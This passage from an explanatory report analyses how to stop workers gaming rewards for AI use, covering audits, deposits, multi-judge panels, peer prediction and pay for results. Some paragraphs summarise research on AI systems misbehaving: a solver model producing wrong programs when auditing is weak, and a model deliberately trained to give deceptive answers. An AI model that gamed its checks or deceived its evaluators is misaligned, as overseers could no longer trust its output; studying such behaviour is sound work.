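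In 1990 the department began to measure employment over the three months after a case closed. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered a survey question about this said their staff now kept track of trainees during those months. Some centres offered childcare or transport, and all of them ended contact after the 13th week, when the measurement period ended. This was still better than delaying paperwork, because childcare may well have helped someone keep a job. A law that took effect in 2000 extended the measurement period to six months and added a comparison of earnings before and after training.

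Each revision made the easiest trick harder, but the revisions took years. An employer with weekly logs can act much faster, but only if someone reads them. Headquarters at the medical-device company had not read them when it cut the query target.

Testing a measure before launch can't replace this work. Marschke and Courty's *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* models a designer who discovers how people game a measure only after rewarding it. In this model, the measure's correlation with the goal changes once it is rewarded. A strong correlation before launch is therefore a reason to try a measure, but the measure still needs checking afterwards.

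### Random audits with a penalty

Suppose people audit a random share of the accepted sessions and penalise any filler they find. If E is the average penalty per accepted filler session, filler breaks even when

0.20 × ($0.50 − E) = $0.05

which gives E = $0.25. This average is the share of sessions audited times the penalty, so a firm that audits 5% of accepted sessions needs a penalty of $5.

If workers find filler that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the penalty has to rise to $8.75. A $9 penalty would be enough even if the judge accepted everything. An audit can therefore deter filler that the judge always accepts, as long as the auditors recognise it.

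Once the filler stops, each worker has about 36 accepted sessions and 1.8 audits a month. The $16 that the firm recovers would cover almost $9 per audit, enough to pay someone for several minutes of review.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they call 10% of genuine sessions filler, an honest worker will pay the $5 penalty once every five or six months. That averages only 90 cents a month, but each wrong penalty takes away most of the $6 that the worker gains from a month of genuine sessions. A firm with 1,000 such workers would impose about 180 wrong penalties a month.

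If auditors recognise only half of the filler they read, the penalty has to double, and so does the harm from each mistake. When the penalty is just large enough to deter filler,

average penalty per accepted genuine session = $0.25 × (share of genuine sessions penalised / share of filler penalised)

where both shares refer to audited sessions. Genuine use stops paying when this average reaches about 17 cents, or when auditors penalise genuine sessions two-thirds as often as filler. An auditor who reads only logs would treat the two employees who summarised the same contract alike. No penalty could then deter one without deterring the other, so auditors sometimes need to ask what a person did with the answer.

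In theory, auditing one session in 2,000 with a $500 penalty deters filler as well as auditing 5% with a $5 penalty, at a hundredth of the auditing cost. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a customer who pays an AI provider more for work that passes inspection. The customer can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a higher payment, so no best contract exists. In practice, customers' budgets limit what they can promise, and few people would accept a tiny chance of a ruinous fine for a 50-cent reward.

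One of the paper's solutions is to let inspections reduce pay but never raise it. In the worked scheme, if a worker can lose only the $0.50 payment, auditors have to check half of all accepted sessions to deter gaming. Excluding a worker from the scheme for a month is a stronger penalty that requires no fine. The worker loses $6 in gains from genuine sessions, which is enough to deter gaming when auditors check 5% of accepted sessions.

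### The auditor's own incentives

So far the auditors have checked whatever the firm asked them to. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study what happens when an auditor also responds to rewards. Their model has a solver, which does the work, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. The solver has no reason to misbehave if

audit rate × penalty > gain from misbehaving

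With a gain of $0.25 and a penalty of $5, this is the condition already derived. (In the paper, the penalty is the gap between the solver's reward for good work and its reward when caught.) The auditor earns C for catching misbehaviour, pays k for each check, and loses a further f if the work turns out to be honest. If h is the share of honest work, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − h) × C − h × f > k

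Suppose C is $20, k is $2 and f is $4. The auditor then has a reason to check only while less than 75% of the work is honest. Above that level, the auditor stops checking and misbehaviour becomes attractive again. The only equilibrium has 75% honest work and a 5% audit rate. Doubling the penalty to $10 halves the audit rate but leaves honesty at 75%, because the auditor checks less as soon as the penalty starts to deter misbehaviour.

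A firm can avoid this by choosing sessions to audit at random and paying auditors a salary to complete the audits, regardless of what they find. It could also include sessions it knows to be filler, to check whether the auditors are reading them.

Agarwal and colleagues instead kept adjusting the rewards. They trained one small coding model to write programs or abstain, and another to write a test that would expose a bug. A controller switched between eight sets of rewards, depending on how well the pair had just done. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, while in two versions with fixed rewards the share ended at about 60%.

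On a separate set of problems, 57% of responses from the model trained with an adjustable reward were wrong programs, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correct code. But the first model abstained so often that it solved fewer problems overall. The researchers used each training method only once, and they could check whether a program worked by running it. A firm can't check a summary or a plan that way, so the experiment is only weak evidence that adjustable rewards would work in a workplace.

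### Fixed rules and hidden labels

Ordinary software can reject some filler, such as exact copies or prompts that arrive faster than anyone can type, before the judge sees it. If such rules catch half of the filler that the judge now accepts, the acceptance rate falls from 20% to 10%, and filler only breaks even. A rule should also stop payments when something breaks, for instance when the software can't read the judge's reply.

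People can work around a simple rule once they know it. Rules are more useful when they check for something that takes real work to produce, such as code that passes tests its author can't edit.

A firm should keep its trusted labels where neither the workers nor any system under test can read them, to prevent the kind of leak Wahi reported. The labels also have to come from recent sessions, because workers keep changing their filler.

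This doesn't take many labels. In the worked scheme, 53% of the accepted sessions are genuine. If workers switched to filler that the judge accepts 80% of the time, that share would drop to 22%. A random sample of 100 accepted sessions measures the share to within about ten percentage points, so a monthly sample of that size would easily reveal the drop.

### Secret or changing criteria

People can't tailor their effort to a rule they don't know. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't. If the employer publishes the rule, the worker concentrates on the easier task. A worker who dislikes risk and can't tell which task will earn more will put effort into both. The paper identifies conditions under which keeping the worker uncertain works better than any transparent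 scheme, even though the worker bears more risk.

A firm could count both the reports an employee drafts with AI and the errors the employee corrects in them, then toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which count earns the bonus. An employee who only drafts might get nothing. But someone who doesn't mind the gamble would still do whatever is easiest, and most people don't worry much about losing a small reward such as a gift card. Keeping employees from knowing which count will matter should therefore work best when the reward is large, but employees also have the strongest claim to know the rules then.

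There are practical as well as moral reasons for that claim. An employee who doesn't know the criteria can't contest a rejection or learn what the firm values. Secrecy can even lead to filler, since staff who are unsure whether managers look at token counts, as at Amazon, may inflate them to be safe.

A firm can publish the criteria and the penalties while keeping secret which sessions it will check. For job training, Courty and Marschke similarly propose measuring employment on a random date within a long window, so that centres have to spread their efforts over the whole period. Tax authorities also do this when they tell people exactly what is expected of them but choose at random which returns to audit.

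### Several judges

A scheme can pay only when several judges agree, as Rally does. If two judges each accept 20% of filler and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 4%, well below the 10% at which filler breaks even. If their errors are correlated, the figure is

share both accept = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each judge's false acceptance rate and ρ is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In the worked scheme, filler pays again once ρ is above about 0.38.

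The correlation between current judges' errors can easily exceed that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). At that correlation, two judges would both accept 13% of filler, down from 20%, but filler would still be worth submitting.

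Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On another set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. However, Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the problem.

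A more varied panel can help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and a majority vote of the three leading models alone was slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

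The paper recommends using a small set of trusted labels to choose how to combine the votes. On eight collections of factual claims, this procedure chose a plain majority every time, so a firm can reasonably start with a majority vote. None of these judges was tested against people trying to get filler approved.

### Refundable deposits

A deposit charges people for bad submissions without requiring an audit. Suppose a worker stakes an amount D on each session and loses it if the judge rejects the session. Filler breaks even when

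0.20 × $0.50 − 0.80 × D = $0.05

so a deposit of 6.25 cents is enough. Honest workers lose it on one session in ten, which costs them less than a cent per session.

The deposit costs honest workers little because the judge rejects filler eight times as often as genuine work. If workers find filler that the judge accepts 80% of the time, the deposit has to rise to $1.75. Honest workers then lose an average of 17.5 cents per session, which is more than they gain, so they stop taking part. A deposit therefore makes a good judge more effective but can't make up for a bad one, whereas an audit by people can.

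Deposits would suit programs like curl's bug bounty, where the problem was the number of false reports, not poor judging. But they would also deter newcomers who are unsure of their work or have little money. An employer could use points or limit the number of attempts instead of taking money from staff.

### Peer prediction

Sometimes a firm pays for opinions, as Yupp did, and has no correct answer to check them against. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their answers help to predict other people's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely a second participant's answer is, before and after it sees the first participant's:

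score = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 25% to 50%, the score is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it instead lowers the estimate from 25% to 12.5%, the score is −0.69. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying when everyone else is honest, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. A second proof relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups. Neither proof covers groups that collude.

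In experiments, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary language-model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

People can find ways to agree that take less work than honest evaluation. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. If everyone grades by length, the grades match perfectly and nobody has to read anything. For a broad class of schemes that rely only on participants' reports, the paper proves that none can guarantee a higher reward for honest work than for such a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues' result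 doesn't contradict this, because in their setting each participant has one private piece of information and there is no shared shortcut.

Checking against a trusted grader is simpler, and Gao and colleagues show that it can need fewer checks. Suppose a firm pays raters to label AI sessions as genuine or filler, and the two are equally common. Careful reading takes four cents' worth of effort and matches the trusted label 90% of the time, while guessing matches it 50% of the time. The firm pays $1 for a match on the sessions it checks and a fixed amount on the rest. Careful reading is worthwhile if

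share checked × (0.90 − 0.50) × $1 ≥ $0.04

which requires checks on 10% of sessions.

If the firm instead pays $1 for matching another rater on the unchecked sessions, raters who all judge by length match every time, while careful raters match 82% of the time. To make careful reading pay better than judging by length, the firm has to check 38% of sessions. Fewer checks may be enough if everyone already reads carefully, since a single rater gains nothing by switching to judging by length.

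Gao and colleagues also report that a grading system using the simple version worked well over three years of a large class. Peer prediction may still save money where trusted labels are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes measuring this by how many trusted checks a scheme is equivalent to.

### Paying for results

All of these designs still reward use. Paying for results removes the reason to send filler, but results are noisy. Suppose a firm pays a monthly bonus if an employee's AI use has visibly saved time. The employee's 40 genuine sessions take $12 of effort and lead to a visible saving in 60% of months. Without them, luck produces one in 30% of months. The bonus has to satisfy

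(0.60 − 0.30) × bonus = $12

so it is $40, and the firm pays $24 a month on average for $12 of effort.

A closer look costs money too. Suppose a manager can review the work for $15, and the review approves a genuine user's month 90% of the time and an idle one's 5% of the time. The firm could then use the visible saving as a first check and pay for the review only when there is one:

| Method | Bonus | Average bonus paid | Average cost of reviews | Total |
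|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible saving only | $40.00 | $24.00 | $0 | $24.00 |
| Review every month | $14.12 | $12.71 | $15.00 | $27.71 |
| Review only after a visible saving | $22.86 | $12.34 | $9.00 | $21.34 |

Saig and colleagues call the last arrangement an adaptive contract. They prove that when the two checks are independent, as in this example, the best contract for getting the highest level of effort can be very simple, paying for at most one result of each check. But when the checks are related, finding the best contract can be extremely hard.

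In their main example, a customer can't see whether a provider has used a cheap model or an expensive one. The customer can first check whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, then have a person compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. A person compares each short answer with the reference, and the customer pays $0.47 if that person prefers the short answer.

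The customer gains $1.00 per answer, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt. The researchers assumed that a good answer was worth $2 and calculated the gain from existing test data, so nobody has yet shown that real providers would respond this way. A provider could also learn to write long answers or please the reviewer.

Delay is harder to fix. The effect of training on someone's earnings can take years to appear, and a bonus paid years later is a weak incentive. Measuring the effect properly also requires a comparison group, because without one, job-training centres could look good by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway. Employees who earn a bonus for time saved could likewise choose tasks that were about to get faster for other reasons. According to Courty and Marschke, a study that used comparison groups at 16 of the 620 or so training centres took seven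 years and cost over $21 million.

A firm can prevent some of this gaming by measuring quality as well as output, for instance by paying for finished documents and deducting for those that colleagues send back. But several people usually contribute to a result. If ten colleagues share a bonus equally, each gets only a tenth of what their own effort adds to it, but if one of them gets the whole bonus, the others have less reason to help.

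### A bonus for thinking without the AI

More use isn't always better use. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out that following an AI's advice takes no effort, so people may follow it even when they would do better alone. Without penalties for mistakes, a person who cares only about pay accepts the advice when

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − (effort / reward)

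If a correct answer pays six cents and thinking takes effort worth two cents, someone who would be right 90% of the time by thinking accepts advice that is right only 57% of the time.

The researchers tested two remedies on 180 people who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could accept the suggestion or answer for themselves. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3p if the answer was their own. The third earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p if the answer was their own and the AI had low confidence on that image. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 each.

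| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | 17.1% | 38.2% | 27.2% |

The flat bonus made people follow the AI much less, but accuracy fell slightly. Some participants admitted choosing to answer for themselves just to collect the bonus, then giving the AI's answer. The 38.2% figure overstates this gaming, because a person and an AI can both be right, and people with the flat bonus answered far more images themselves.

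The targeted bonus helped most where people tended to do better than the AI, raising accuracy there from 49.9% to 57.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and participants worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 for the group without a bonus. The design is therefore better suited to work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, than to work where speed matters.

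An employer could apply the same idea by paying one bonus for using AI on tasks where it reliably helps and another for working independently on tasks where it doesn't. Under a usage count, the group that followed the AI most would have ranked first.

### No reward for use

Peter Cappelli, a columnist on talent management, thinks employers should drop quotas and individual incentives for AI use. In HRM Asia's *Incentives for AI use*, he argues that useful changes usually cut across several jobs, so one employee can't make them alone. He would give time and resources to groups that have a clear idea of what to change, and make sure nobody suffers for a failed experiment. Groups that succeed would show others how they did it. He would still reward groups that improve how they work.

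In the worked scheme, if workers did their 40 genuine sessions without payment, the firm would gain $80 a month from each worker and nobody would have a reason to send filler. With payments and perfect deterrence, it gains $62. Training or better tools that made genuine use worthwhile to workers without payment would therefore be the better choice if they cost less than $18 a month per worker.

They may not succeed, though. CHRO Association's *Why employers need an AI incentive model* takes the opposite view, that a new tool isn't enough because employees need a personal benefit. It comes from a trade body for personnel chiefs and, like Cappelli's article, offers more argument than evidence. The two views overlap, since the association also wants employers to reward innovation and not just usage, for example with seed funding for good ideas. Cappelli adds that people won't bother to become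 more productive if they expect it to bring only more of the same work or the loss of their job, a fear that neither a bonus nor a training course removes.

| Design | Gaming it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller or capped reward | Filler in bulk | May end genuine use first | Moderate: theory and one company's quota cut |
| Revised measures | Tricks with timing and definitions | Constant monitoring, new tricks | Moderate: 20 years of one programme |
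| Random audits by people | Filler that fools the judge | Reviewers' time, wrong penalties | Moderate: clear theory and use in one large class |
| Fixed rules and hidden labels | Copies, scripts, leaked answers | Easy to work around known rules | Limited: field reports |
| Secret criteria | Effort only on the easiest task | Risk and unfairness to workers | Limited: theory |
| Several judges | Filler that fools one judge | Shared errors | Strong on shared errors, none on gaming under pay |
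| Deposits | Floods of poor submissions | Fail with a weak judge, deter beginners | Limited: calculation |
| Peer prediction | Careless or dishonest opinions | Agreement on shortcuts | Mixed: conflicting theory, good results with models |
| Pay for results, with adaptive checks | Use that brings no benefit | Delay, luck, shared credit | Limited: theory and simulation |
| Targeted bonus for independent work | Following AI advice to save effort | Slower work | Moderate: one experiment, small gain |
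| No reward for use | All filler sent for a reward | Use may stay low | Limited: mostly argument |
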